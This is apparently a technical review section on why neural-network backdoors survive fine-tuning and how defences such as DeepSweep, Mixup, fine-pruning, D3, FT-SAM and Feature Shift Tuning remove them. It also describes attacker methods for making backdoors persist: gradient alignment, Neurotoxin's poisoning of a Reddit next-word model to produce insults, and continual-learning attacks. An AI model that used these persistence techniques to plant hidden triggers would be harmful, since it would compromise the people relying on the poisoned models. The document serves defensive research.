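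Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) chose the image transformations for **DeepSweep** by experiment. They tested 71 on networks with three different backdoors and discarded any that reduced accuracy below 70% on any of the networks. From the rest, they kept the six with the lowest average ASR. One distorts the image like a lens, three smooth out isolated pixels, one shrinks the image and pads it back to size, and one randomly shifts, rotates and scales it.

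They then applied all six to 10,000 clean images and fine-tuned each network on the transformed images for five epochs. In the full method, they also applied three of the six to every input to the repaired network. The table gives clean accuracy followed by the ASR, both in per cent.

| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on transformed images | Transformed inputs only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
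| Faint noise, CIFAR-10 | 90.0 / 98.5 | 78.5 / 39.0 | 61.0 / 42.0 | 81.0 / 18.0 |
| Small corner pattern, CIFAR-10 | 89.5 / 99.0 | 80.0 / 11.0 | 64.5 / 13.5 | 82.5 / 8.0 |
| Watermark, faces | 96.0 / 100 | 90.0 / 0.0 | 40.0 / 36.0 | 91.0 / 1.0 |

(The "transformed inputs only" column uses all six transformations.)

Fine-tuning alone worked well against the watermark, but it left an ASR of up to 100% when the attacker used a square patch on the same face data. Qiu and colleagues therefore considered transforming the inputs necessary. Across their eight attacks, the full method lowered mean ASR from 95.4% to 5.3% and mean clean accuracy from 90.7% to 83.1%.

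Much of this success probably comes from altering the triggered images, which standard fine-tuning never does. Before fine-tuning, the random shift, rotation and scaling cut the ASR of the small corner pattern to 25%, though the watermark kept an ASR of 87%. The fine-tuning partly served to teach the network to handle distorted images. On the face data, all six input transformations together reduced accuracy to 40%, and fine-tuning on similarly transformed images brought it back to 84%.

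The experiments also gave the defender unusual advantages. As Karim and colleagues point out, DeepSweep assumes that the defender knows the triggers, because it uses triggered images to choose the transformations. Qiu and colleagues tested the chosen transformations on five attacks they had not used in the search, but three were variants of Trojan, which they had used. The 10,000 clean images amount to 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set and about 90% of the face training set. Qiu and colleagues did not compare their method with fine-tuning on the same images without the transformations, so the results do not show how much of the drop in ASR came from augmentation.

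**Neural Mask Fine-Tuning** is the method in which Karim and colleagues keep the network's weights fixed and train one multiplier per neuron. It relies on Mixup, for which they offer a mathematical argument. A defender who does not know the trigger $\delta$ cannot carry out the ideal repair, training on triggered images with their correct labels, but Karim and colleagues prove for a simplified two-class network that

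$$L_{\text{Mixup}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big) \qquad \text{if } \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon .$$

If the Mixup loss on the clean set is low, the loss on triggered images with their true labels must also be low, so the trigger no longer works. The result covers only triggers whose size is within the limit $\varepsilon$, which depends on the images and the network.

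The proof also assumes that the network's gradient at the trigger is no larger than its gradient at a clean image. A backdoored network responds far more strongly to its trigger than to an ordinary change of the same size, so this comes close to assuming that the repair has already worked. The proof gives a reason to try Mixup but does not guarantee that it removes a backdoor.

Mixup worked better than four other kinds of augmentation when Karim and colleagues used each to repair CIFAR-10 networks with 1% clean data. RandAugment applies several randomly chosen alterations to each image, and AugMix blends differently altered versions of the same image. The table again gives clean accuracy followed by the ASR.

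| Augmentation | BadNets | SIG | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 90.8 / 1.7 | 87.2 / 0.1 | 93.2 / 0.3 |
| Cutout | 87.5 / 5.3 | 85.4 / 5.3 | 92.7 / 100 |
| CutMix | 87.0 / 7.4 | 86.2 / 6.3 | 92.6 / 99.6 |
| AugMix | 87.9 / 6.1 | 86.6 / 5.2 | 92.7 / 100 |
| RandAugment | 62.0 / 35.4 | 82.4 / 4.8 | 80.7 / 58.5 |

The results for Blended are the opposite of what Li and colleagues found, although both groups used random noise at an opacity of 0.2 as the trigger. In the earlier test, the ASR was 99% after Mixup and 15% after Cutout. Here it was 0.3% after Mixup and 100% after Cutout. The groups also disagree about SIG, which survived Cutout in the earlier test but not in this one.

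The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Li and colleagues trained all the weights of a small network on 5% clean data with a 3-pixel Cutout square. Karim and colleagues trained only multipliers in a larger network, on 1% clean data with the default Cutout settings for CIFAR-10. Their baseline suggests that the choice of what to train matters. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights on the same data left an ASR of only 4.8% for Blended. The failure of Cutout with the multipliers therefore does not mean that fine-tuning needs Mixup.

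Two further results from the same work indicate that augmentation has only a small effect. When Karim and colleagues repaired networks with 10 or 100 clean images, leaving out the strong augmentation raised the ASR by at most about seven points and usually improved clean accuracy slightly. The multipliers therefore removed most of the backdoor without strong augmentation.

They also added strong augmentation to FT-SAM, which, like standard fine-tuning, trains all the weights. Across four attacks, the ASR changed by less than two points, while clean accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.6 points. FT-SAM had already brought the ASR below 5% in all four cases, so there was little left to remove. The result is weaker evidence about attacks that fine-tuning normally fails to remove.

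### Keeping accuracy or removing the trigger response

There is stronger evidence that augmentation helps to preserve clean accuracy than that it removes backdoors. In an experiment on text classifiers, fine-tuning without augmentation cut the ASR of a BadNets attack on film reviews from 100% to 16.5%, but it also cut accuracy from 91.6% to 62.5%. Fine-tuning with four methods of altering the text left accuracy at 81.6% and the ASR at 13.9%. Across this and two other datasets, the four methods together raised accuracy by 18 to 19 points and lowered the ASR by only 2 to 3 points.

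Accuracy also rose with each added method, as one would expect if the main problem was overfitting to a small clean set. The benefit is probably smaller for image classifiers, because there is less accuracy to recover. In the two main benchmark comparisons, which used some augmentation, fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by at most about three points on average.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* also uses augmentation to improve accuracy. Its method trains on poisoned data in three stages. It first isolates suspicious examples, then trains on the full dataset to recover clean accuracy, and finally makes the network unlearn the suspicious examples. It uses augmentation only in the second stage.

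More augmentation can lower accuracy. When Karim and colleagues repaired the BadNets network, RandAugment lowered accuracy from 92% to 62%. In the test by Li and colleagues, Mixup lowered it by 5.6 points on average and Cutout by 2.0. Crop, flip and a small Cutout square are milder, and crop and flip more than halved the error rate in ordinary training on the full CIFAR-10. None of the experiments described here measures the separate effects of crop, flip and small-square Cutout on a small clean set.

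A defender can measure how each augmentation affects accuracy by fine-tuning with and without it and comparing the results on held-out clean images. This comparison cannot measure the effect on an unknown trigger, and assuming an effect is risky because the results for Blended conflict.

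## Studies of weights and features that explain why backdoors survive

Experiments with learning rates and augmentation show which backdoors disappear, but not why. Several groups have therefore measured how fine-tuning changes the weights and how the network represents triggered images. The differences between their explanations are easier to follow in a classifier with only two weights.

### A classifier with two weights

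Suppose a network has to tell birds from trucks, and its lower layers reduce every image to two numbers. The normal feature $s$ is 1 for a bird and −1 for a truck. The trigger feature $t$ is 1 if the image carries the trigger and 0 if it does not. A logistic classifier turns the two numbers into a probability of "bird":

$$p = \sigma(as + bt), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With $a = 4$ and $b = 8$, a clean truck has a score of −4 and a 1.8% probability of being labeled a bird. Adding the trigger raises the score to 4 and the probability to 98.2%, so the backdoor works.

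If $y$ is 1 for the label "bird" and 0 for "truck", the gradients of the usual classification loss are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (p-y)\,s, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (p-y)\,t .$$

Clean images have $t = 0$, so the gradient for the trigger weight $b$ is zero and only weight decay can change $b$. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.0001, 400 steps multiply $b$ by about 0.99996, reducing it from 8 to 7.9997.

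The normal weight $a$ does grow, because $p$ never quite reaches 0 or 1. A larger $a$ makes trucks harder to mistake for birds, and the backdoor would fail once $a$ passed 8. But the gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more certain. Plain gradient descent without weight decay, at a learning rate of 0.001, would need about 2.9 million steps to raise $a$ to 8.

Suppose that an augmentation, such as the black border from random crop, looks a little like the trigger and gives a clean truck $t = 0.3$. Its score rises to −1.6 and $p$ to 16.8%, so the gradient for $b$ is $0.168 \times 0.3 = 0.05$. Because the image is still labeled "truck", each step now lowers $b$. At a learning rate of 0.1, 80 steps on such images would lower $b$ to about 7.7 and raise $a$ to about 4.9. A truck with the full trigger would still have a 95% probability of being a bird. Images that slightly resemble the trigger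 weaken the backdoor, but their effect shrinks as the classifier assigns higher probabilities to their true labels.

### Dormant neurons

Liu and colleagues made a similar argument about real networks in *Fine-Pruning*. Their networks use ReLU neurons, which output $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant (the bias). When $z$ is negative, small changes to the weights leave the output at zero, so the neuron's weights receive no gradient. A neuron that is dormant on every clean image and active on triggered ones therefore behaves like the feature $t$ in the toy model, because fine-tuning on clean images produces no gradient to change it.

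"Fine-Pruning" (Liu et al., 2018) compared average activations on clean and triggered inputs and found neurons in the face and speech networks that respond mainly to the trigger. Pruning the neurons least active on clean inputs until clean accuracy fell by about 4% left an attack success rate of 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for traffic signs. Pruning followed by fine-tuning left rates of 0%, 2% and 29%, respectively.

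Dormant neurons clearly mattered in these networks, but the argument does not fit all the results. Fine-tuning alone completely removed the backdoor from the face network, where the dormant neurons were easy to see and fine-tuning should therefore have failed. This may be because a neuron with an average activation near zero can still respond to a few clean images, which would give its weights a small gradient.

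Fine-tuning can also make a deep network forget a trigger that never appears in the clean set, because the network's layers use the same weights for clean and triggered images. In the toy model, $t$ is a fixed input, but in a deep network the lower layers compute it. For example, a filter that responds to the edge of a wheel might also help to detect a corner patch. If fine-tuning adjusts that filter, the trigger neuron receives a different input and may no longer activate, even though its own weights have not changed. The same adjustment could instead strengthen the neuron's response.

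An attacker can deliberately make clean and triggered inputs share more neurons. Liu and colleagues trained a clean network, deleted its dormant neurons and trained the rest on poisoned data. They then restored the deleted neurons with lower biases to keep them inactive. In the speech and traffic-sign networks, clean and triggered inputs then activated the same 3% to 15% of neurons in the last convolutional layer. Fine-tuning worked much better on the traffic-sign network but not on the speech network, which suggests that dormancy is not the only obstacle to removing backdoors.

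### How a clean training step changes the backdoor loss

The effect of sharing depends on the direction in which clean images push the weights. A plain fine-tuning step moves the weights by $-\eta \nabla L_c$, where $L_c$ is the clean loss. If the step is small, the backdoor loss $L_b$ changes by approximately

$$L_b(w - \eta\nabla L_c) - L_b(w) \;\approx\; -\eta\, \nabla L_b \cdot \nabla L_c .$$

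When the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative, so a fine-tuning step on clean images raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. When the gradients are at right angles, the step has no first-order effect on the backdoor loss. When they point in similar directions, the step strengthens the backdoor.

For a truck with the trigger in the toy model, the gradient of the backdoor loss is $(0.018, -0.018)$ and the clean gradient is $(-0.018, 0)$. Their dot product is about −0.0003, so fine-tuning on clean data weakens the backdoor, but extremely slowly.

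An attacker can use the same formula to protect a backdoor by aligning the two gradients. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) derives an upper bound on the backdoor loss that tightens as the alignment improves. *BadCLIP++* (2026) gives a bound for a single fine-tuning step on clean data, which also depends on the curvature of the loss and holds only if the learning rate is small enough.

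If the weights are at a minimum of the backdoor loss, $\nabla L_b$ is zero and the first-order effect disappears. The change then depends on the curvature. For a move of length $r$ in direction $u$,

$$L_b(w + ru) - L_b(w) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^2\, u^\top H u ,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss. Moving twice as far in the same direction raises the loss four times as much, and moving a tenth as far raises it only a hundredth as much. This could help to explain why backdoors survive a low learning rate and disappear at a high one. If the loss is flat in the direction of the move, so that $u^\top H u$ is close to zero, even a long move may leave the backdoor working.

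### Distance from the starting weights

Wei, Liu and Zha (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, measured how the backdoor loss changes with distance. They fine-tuned networks with four different backdoors, using all the clean data they had so that a shortage of data could not affect the result. They then drew a straight line from the backdoored weights $w_0$ through the fine-tuned weights $w_{\text{ft}}$ and tested networks along it:

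$$w_\tau = w_0 + \tau\,(w_{\text{ft}} - w_0), \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 2 .$$

Between $\tau = 0$ and $\tau = 1$, the clean loss fell steadily. The backdoor loss hardly changed for WaNet, Input-Aware and SSBA but rose for BadNets. Beyond $\tau = 1$, where the weights are further from the starting point than fine-tuning took them, the backdoor loss rose substantially and the ASR fell, with little damage to the clean loss. Wei and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning often gets stuck in a "backdoor region", meaning the weights near the starting point for which the backdoor loss stays below a chosen threshold.

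They explain the rise with the second-order formula, assuming that the backdoored network starts at a minimum of the backdoor loss. The attacker's training does not guarantee this, because it minimises the clean and backdoor losses together. At a minimum of the combined loss with 10% poisoned data, and ignoring weight decay, the gradients satisfy

$$0.9\,\nabla L_c + 0.1\,\nabla L_b = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla L_b = -9\,\nabla L_c .$$

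The two gradients need not be zero. If they are nonzero, they point in exactly opposite directions, so even a short fine-tuning step on clean data weakens the backdoor. In practice, both gradients are small in a network that fits nearly all its training images, and the clean set may contain images that were not used in training. The assumption is therefore a reasonable approximation, but training does not guarantee it.

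The formula also allows only a fourfold rise in backdoor loss between $\tau = 1$ and $\tau = 2$. If the loss rose by 0.01 at $\tau = 1$, it would rise by 0.04 at $\tau = 2$, and the target label would still have a probability of about 96%. The formula therefore doesn't fully explain a curve that is almost flat up to $\tau = 1$ and then climbs steeply. Wei and colleagues called the formula a theoretical justification in the 2024 version of the paper, but the later version treats it as a local approximation and leaves a more rigorous analysis to future work.

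Whether fine-tuning moves a model out of the backdoor region depends on more than the attack. In the paper's main comparison, fine-tuning on 5% clean data lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 1.7% for Input-Aware and 17.1% for WaNet, two of the backdoors that survived up to $\tau = 1$ in the path experiment.

Wei and colleagues designed Distance-Driven Detoxification, or D3, to push the network further from its starting weights while keeping the clean loss low. With $v$ for the weights whose distance counts and $v_0$ for their starting values, D3 minimises

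$$-\lVert v - v_0 \rVert + \lambda \max\big(0,\; L_c(w) - c\big) .$$

The first term rewards distance, and the second penalises a clean loss above the limit $c = 0.1$, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. D3 measures distance only in the network's linear layers, which in PreAct-ResNet18 means the last layer, because counting all the weights could make the network overfit the small clean set. D3 also holds the overall size of $v$ fixed, because multiplying all the linear-layer weights by ten would create a large distance without changing which class has the highest score.

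On CIFAR-10, D3 lowered the mean ASR over seven attacks to 0.5%, compared with 38.9% for standard fine-tuning, with almost the same clean accuracy. Raising $\lambda$ gives more weight to clean accuracy and less to distance. When Wei and colleagues raised it from 1 to 40, the mean ASR over three attacks rose from 0.2% to 9.4%, and clean accuracy rose from 90.0% to 92.5%.

They also tested whether a flatter starting point protects a backdoor, as the second-order formula suggests. They trained BadNets networks with a method that searches for flat minima. As they increased the search's strength, the ASR after standard fine-tuning rose from 26% to 71%, while the ASR after D3 was at most 1.2%.

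### Small gradients in all the neurons

Zhu and colleagues examined the 512 individual neurons in the last convolutional layer after one of the unsuccessful repairs in their benchmark comparison. In that case, fine-tuning had lowered Blended's ASR only from 97.7% to 82.2%.

To find the neurons most involved in the backdoor, they measured each neuron's trigger-activated change (TAC), the difference between its activation on clean images and on the same images with the trigger. They sorted the neurons by TAC and measured the size of each neuron's gradient on the first batch of fine-tuning. All the gradients were very small, with no clear difference between high-TAC and low-TAC neurons. If dormancy were the main problem, the backdoor neurons should have had much smaller gradients than the others.

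The sizes of the neurons' weights also hardly changed during fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues think this is because the backdoored network already fits the clean images. In the toy model, this fit corresponds to the factor $p - y$, which is close to zero for every image that the network classifies correctly with confidence. The measurements cover one layer, one attack and one batch, and they would miss a change in the direction of a neuron's weights that left their overall size the same.

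Another experiment in the same paper supports their view. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after deleting the neurons least active on clean images, after fine-tuning, and after both.

| Attack | Pruning alone (%) | Fine-tuning alone (%) | Pruning, then fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Blended | 99.3 | 82.2 | 8.3 |
| Input-Aware | 99.9 | 65.9 | 11.0 |
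| LF | 99.8 | 93.9 | 21.3 |

Pruning alone left all four backdoors intact, so they did not depend on the deleted neurons. It lowered clean accuracy by about ten points, and the additional errors on clean images gave fine-tuning larger gradients. This probably explains much of the improvement from pruning before fine-tuning. Pruning first did not help against every attack, and for the clean-label attack it raised the final attack success rate from 10.8% to 78.7%.

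Implementation details can also affect what a fine-pruning result means. In Xu and colleagues' first version of the code, later training gave the deleted channels new weights, so the final network was not pruned.

To get larger changes than standard fine-tuning produces, Zhu and colleagues proposed FT-SAM, which adapts a method called sharpness-aware minimisation. It solves

$$\min_w \; \max_{\epsilon} \; L_c(w + \epsilon), \qquad \lVert T_w^{-1}\epsilon \rVert \le \rho .$$

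Here $\epsilon$ is a temporary shift of the weights, $\rho$ limits its size, and $T_w$ is a diagonal matrix containing the absolute values of the weights. At each step, the computer shifts the weights in the direction that raises the clean loss:

$$\epsilon = \rho\, \frac{T_w^2\, \nabla L_c(w)}{\lVert T_w \nabla L_c(w) \rVert} .$$

FT-SAM, the fine-tuning method proposed by Zhu and colleagues, temporarily shifts the weights, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The shift grows with the square of a weight's size, so if two weights have equal gradients but one is ten times larger, its shift is 100 times larger. Zhu and colleagues chose this scaling because neurons with a high trigger-activated change (TAC), which measures how much a neuron's activation changes when the trigger is added to an input, also tended to have large weights.

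FT-SAM lowered Blended's ASR to 4.9% and shrank the weights, especially in the neurons whose weights were largest at the start. The features of triggered images, which had formed a separate cluster, now lay among those of clean images. This result is consistent with the idea that large weights sustain the backdoor. It does not establish that idea, because FT-SAM reduced weights throughout the layer, and the weight perturbations it uses during training also raise the clean loss, which gives the whole network larger gradients.

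### Poisoning rate and entangled features

The amount of poisoned data also affects how a network represents the trigger. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* reports tests of four attacks on CIFAR-10 with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. At rates of 10% or more, both standard fine-tuning and linear probing worked well. Linear probing brought the attack success rate below 5% for all four attacks and reduced accuracy less than standard fine-tuning did. At lower rates both methods generally failed, although they still worked against the clean-label attack at 5%.

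Linear probing's success is surprising because it leaves the features unchanged. High poisoning rates also don't always give good results. Zhu and colleagues used a 10% rate too, but after fine-tuning the attack success rate (ASR) was still more than 80% for both Blended and SSBA. The two studies used different variants of the same network, and the study that varied the poisoning rate used learning rates up to three times higher.

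At rates of 1% and 0.5%, fine-tuning lowered the mean ASR only from 89.9% to 74.4%. Most of this drop came from SSBA, whose backdoor was already weak. Without SSBA, the mean fell from 98.3% to 92.0%.

The researchers then plotted the features of networks with the Blended backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 10%, triggered images formed a group separate from real images of the target class, but at 1% the two groups overlapped. The researchers call the features at the lower rate entangled and argue that fine-tuning does not change them enough to separate them.

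Entanglement matters because the last layer cannot give different labels to images with the same features. In the toy model, entanglement would mean that the trigger changes a truck's normal feature $s$ from −1 to 1 instead of setting $t$ to 1. A triggered truck would then have the same features as a bird, so every fine-tuning step on clean data that raises the classifier's confidence on birds would also strengthen the backdoor.

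This seems to contradict the dormant-neuron argument, under which a backdoor in entirely separate neurons should be the hardest to remove. Both can be true if fine-tuning works best when the separation is partial. Triggered images need features different enough from those of the target class to get a different label, but they must also activate enough of the same neurons as clean images for gradients from clean data to affect the backdoor. The plots cannot show how much the neurons overlap, because they compress hundreds of features into two dimensions and mainly preserve which images are close neighbours.

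To test whether larger feature changes would help, the researchers gave the networks a new last layer with random weights. FT-init then trains the whole network, while FE-tuning freezes the new layer and trains only the layers below it. The table gives averages over the four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

| Method | Layers trained | Mean ASR (%) | Mean clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
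| No repair | none | 89.9 | 94.7 |
| Linear probing | last layer | 90.9 | 94.4 |
| Standard fine-tuning | all | 74.4 | 92.6 |
| FT-init | all, with a new last layer | 52.6 | 93.6 |
| FE-tuning | all except the new last layer | 15.1 | 91.8 |

A new, randomly initialized last layer may adapt to the old features during fine-tuning, so that the lower layers change little. Freezing the new layer forces the lower layers to produce features that fit its random weights. This freezing removes most backdoors but lowers accuracy by about three points, and one clean-label backdoor still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 65%.

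Feature Shift Tuning (FST) tries to keep the benefit without the accuracy loss. It also begins with a random last layer, but trains all the layers and penalises similarity to the old last layer. With $B$ for the weights of the lower layers, it solves

$$\min_{B,\,v}\; L_c(B, v) + \alpha\, \langle v, v_0 \rangle, \qquad \lVert v \rVert = \lVert v_0 \rVert .$$

The inner product $\langle v, v_0\rangle$ is largest when the new weights $v$ point in the same direction as the old weights $v_0$, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. After every step, the method rescales $v$ to the length of $v_0$, so larger weights alone cannot lower the inner product.

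With 2% clean data and ten epochs, FST reduced the mean attack success rate (ASR) to 0.5% across 19 attack settings on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 93.1%. In the same settings, the mean ASR was 43.9% after FT-init and 11.8% after FE-tuning. One of the attacks, Adaptive-Blend, is designed to entangle clean and triggered features. FST lowered its ASR from 83.0% to 1.4%, and the triggered images then formed a group separate from the target class.

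FST and D3 have different justifications but push the last layer in nearly the same way. When $v$ and $v_0$ have the same length,

$$\lVert v - v_0 \rVert^2 = 2\lVert v_0 \rVert^2 - 2\langle v, v_0\rangle ,$$

so increasing the distance is the same as reducing the inner product. D3's success therefore does not show that total distance from the starting weights is what matters. It measures only the distance in the linear layers, and the lower layers may be changing mainly to keep up with a new last layer.

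### Removal as a form of forgetting

Networks trained on one task and then on another often lose much of their ability to do the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and usually try to prevent it, but it is useful to a defender because the backdoor is an earlier task that the network should forget.

A common way to analyse forgetting is to treat the network's output as a linear function of small changes in its weights. Let $f(x)$ be the score before it becomes a probability. For two classes, one step on $n$ clean images $x_i$ changes the score of a triggered image $\tilde{x}$ by approximately

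$$-\frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i} (p_i - y_i)\, K(\tilde{x}, x_i), \qquad K(\tilde{x}, x_i) = \nabla_w f(\tilde{x}) \cdot \nabla_w f(x_i) .$$

The function $K$, known as the neural tangent kernel, measures how much training on one image affects the score of another. Each explanation of why a backdoor survives corresponds to a different part of this sum. If dormant neurons carry the backdoor, the trigger contributes little to $K$. If the network already fits the clean images, $p_i - y_i$ is small for every image. If features are entangled, $K$ is large between triggered images and images of the target class, so training on birds raises the "bird" score of a triggered truck. More than one explanation can apply to the same network. The formula omits curvature, which becomes important when the weights move further.

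*Selective Amnesia* (2022) describes a repair that deliberately makes the errors $p_i - y_i$ large. The defender first trains the network on images with random labels, so that it forgets both its ordinary task and the backdoor, and then restores the ordinary task by training on a small clean set. An analysis based on the same kernel supports the claim that this second stage does not restore the backdoor, because ordinary classification competes with recognition of the trigger.

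Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, set a stricter standard for removal than a low ASR. The repaired network should give the same outputs as one trained only on the clean task, for both clean and triggered images. Using a linear approximation, they conclude that repair training should move the weights in the direction opposite to the changes that created the backdoor and orthogonal to the changes that learned the clean task.

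Clean images usually push the weights in directions that matter for the clean task. Earlier work found that clean and backdoor gradients tend to be at right angles, so standard fine-tuning would have little direct effect on the backdoor. The proposed remedy is to train on altered images with their true labels. The alterations make the backdoored network give the target label but leave the original object recognisable.

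The conclusion depends on the linear approximation and on treating the clean and backdoor tasks as nearly independent. The paper acknowledges that some attacks entangle the two tasks. Against such attacks, a defender cannot weaken the backdoor without also affecting clean accuracy.

### What a successful remedy proves

FT-SAM, FE-tuning, FST and training on random labels all temporarily raise the clean loss, and D3 tends to do the same by moving the last layer. All five therefore give the network larger gradients than standard fine-tuning does. Their success is good evidence that standard fine-tuning changes the network too little. It does not establish whether large weights, distance or entangled features are the main obstacle to removing backdoors, because a method can work for reasons other than the one that inspired it.

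The comparison between FT-init and FE-tuning is more informative because the methods differ only in whether the new last layer is trained. The large gap in ASR suggests that replacing the last layer is not enough and that the lower layers need to change. But freezing the random last layer probably also forces the lower layers to move further. Separating the two effects would require comparing repairs that move the lower layers equally far in different directions.

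Different repairs also seem to produce similar networks. Min and colleagues mixed the weights of networks repaired by five defences, including FT-SAM and FST, with the weights of a network given the ideal repair, which uses the real trigger. The backdoor stayed inactive in all the mixtures. The five defences thus reached the same general region of weights, although the relearning tests showed that they had removed the backdoor less thoroughly than the ideal repair did.

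## Durable backdoors in classifiers

Most attackers in the experiments so far did nothing to protect their backdoors against fine-tuning, yet some of the backdoors survived it. A backdoor is durable if it keeps a high attack success rate (ASR) after further training on clean data. It may survive without the attacker having planned for it, for example because the defender's learning rate is too low. The attacker may also have optimised it to persist, often by keeping it in weights that later training hardly changes, or built it into a part of the network that training on clean data cannot change.

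### Durability by circumstance

Low poisoning rates and small clean sets help an ordinary backdoor survive, as earlier sections described. Halving the learning rate can have an even larger effect. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned backdoored traffic-sign networks for 50 epochs on 5% clean data. The ASR of BadNets was 93.3% at a learning rate of 0.005 and 3.1% at 0.01. For Blended, the figures were 52.7% and 1.9%.

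After the BadNets repairs, clean accuracy was 97.3% at the lower rate and 97.2% at the higher one, too close to show which rate had worked.

### Wearing a backdoor down through routine updates

Companies often fine-tune deployed networks because the data those networks receive change over time. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) measured how long backdoors last under such updates. They define a backdoor's survivability as the largest number of updates after poisoning stops for which the attack success rate stays above a chosen threshold, which they set at 50%. They counted up to 14 updates.

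They trained networks on half of CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, or half of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and used the other half for 15 updates. To imitate changing data, they rotated the digits by another 4 degrees before each update, or slightly shifted the colours of the photographs. Without updates, accuracy would have fallen from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the photographs.

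The attacker poisoned 10% of the data once, either in the initial training or in the first update. The attack success rate fell for BadNets, Blended and WaNet as clean updates accumulated, while clean accuracy stayed about the same. Backdoors from the initial training usually lasted longer than those from an update, perhaps because the initial training spreads them more widely through the network. Backdoors with more visible triggers also lasted longer. Larger changes in the data made backdoors fade sooner, since the network had to change more to fit the new data.

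Li and colleagues also proved that fine-tuning removes backdoors under certain conditions. If a share $\alpha$ of the training data carries the trigger, the number of steps that brings the weights within a distance $\epsilon$ of the best weights for clean data is

$$\frac{\alpha\,\gamma_p}{\epsilon\,\big(\alpha\,\sigma_p + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma_b\big)} .$$

Here $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_p$ are the smallest curvatures of the clean loss and the backdoor loss, and $\gamma_p$ is the largest curvature of the backdoor loss. If both losses have the same smallest curvature $\sigma$, the expression becomes $\alpha\gamma_p/(\epsilon\sigma)$, so doubling the poisoning rate doubles the number of steps.

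The proof assumes that both losses are strongly convex, or bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, so training on clean data leads to the same weights from any start. Deep networks can have many minima, some of which may contain the backdoor, so the proof leaves out the main obstacle defenders face. It also assumes that the fine-tuning data come from the same distribution as the original data, which was not true in the experiments.

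In the formula, a higher poisoning rate always means more steps, but in the experiments, survivability rose with the poisoning rate and then fell, reaching zero at high rates for every attack on both datasets. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning works better when the attacker has poisoned at least 10% of the data, although the rate at which survivability peaks varies.

The way the owner updates the network made the largest difference. Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced survivability to zero, but after 15 updates accuracy had dropped to 91% on the digits and 60% on the photographs. A schedule that steadily raises the rate to 0.5 during each update and then lowers it to zero avoided most of this loss. In most cases one such update removed the backdoor, and final accuracy was 99% on the digits and 91% on the photographs. Training for more epochs was less reliable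 and took more computation. The rising and falling schedule resembles one cycle of super-fine-tuning, the alternating schedule of Sha and colleagues, and the result supports their case for briefly using a high rate.

This is the main evidence that routine fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor, but the conditions favoured the defender. For CIFAR-10, the updates used 25,000 clean images in total, ten times the size of the usual clean set. The attacker controlled only the training data and stopped after one round of poisoning. When Li and colleagues let the attacker keep poisoning later updates, the backdoors lasted longer.

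A weakened backdoor can also be harder to detect. To catch such backdoors, the researchers let Neural Cleanse accept patches that work on only half of the images, but this raised the average anomaly score of clean networks to 2.27. Any score above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor, so the test would have wrongly flagged many clean networks.

### Backdoors optimised to persist

An attacker who expects further training can make the backdoor more likely to survive it. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) observe in *Neurotoxin* that a small share of the weights accounts for most of the length of a typical gradient. Their attack on federated learning avoids the weights that honest participants change most, so later updates are less likely to overwrite the backdoor.

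They tested it mainly on a model that predicts the next word in Reddit comments, where the backdoor made the model complete certain phrases with insults. Like Lachnit and Karame, they measured lifespan as the number of rounds before the attack's success rate falls to 50%. The number of rounds the attacker took part in varied between tests, so the useful comparison in the table is between the two attacks in each row.

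| Test on Reddit comments | Ordinary attack (rounds) | Neurotoxin (rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 11 | 67 |
| Three-word trigger | 78 | 123 |
| Two-word trigger | 54 | 93 |
| One-word trigger | 32 | 122 |
| 100 participants per round | 56 | 154 |

The advantage was larger for the one-word trigger than for the longer ones. Honest participants use common words all the time, so their updates quickly overwrite an ordinary backdoor triggered by one of those words. In the test with 100 participants per round, the attacker sent only 150 of the 300,000 updates.

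In tests on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues also found that the backdoor loss had lower curvature after Neurotoxin than after the ordinary attack. Lower curvature should make the backdoor last longer, according to the second-order formula in the previous section.

In all these tests, the server limited the size of each participant's update, a common defence, but Neurotoxin still worked. Adding a little random noise to the updates helped more, cutting Neurotoxin's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41 and the ordinary attack's from 17 to 13. Noise reaches every weight, including those that honest participants leave alone, which probably explains why it shortened Neurotoxin's lifespan more. Another defence, which applies only the largest changes in each update and so discards many that Neurotoxin relies on, weakened the attack but did not stop it.

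**Continual learning** can also help a backdoor survive, because it trains a network on a series of tasks and uses special methods to keep the network from forgetting earlier ones. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and planted backdoors during the first. Ordinary backdoors still faded. On an example image of a dog, a clean-label attack stopped working at the second task, BadNets at the third and an attack with varying triggers at the fourth.

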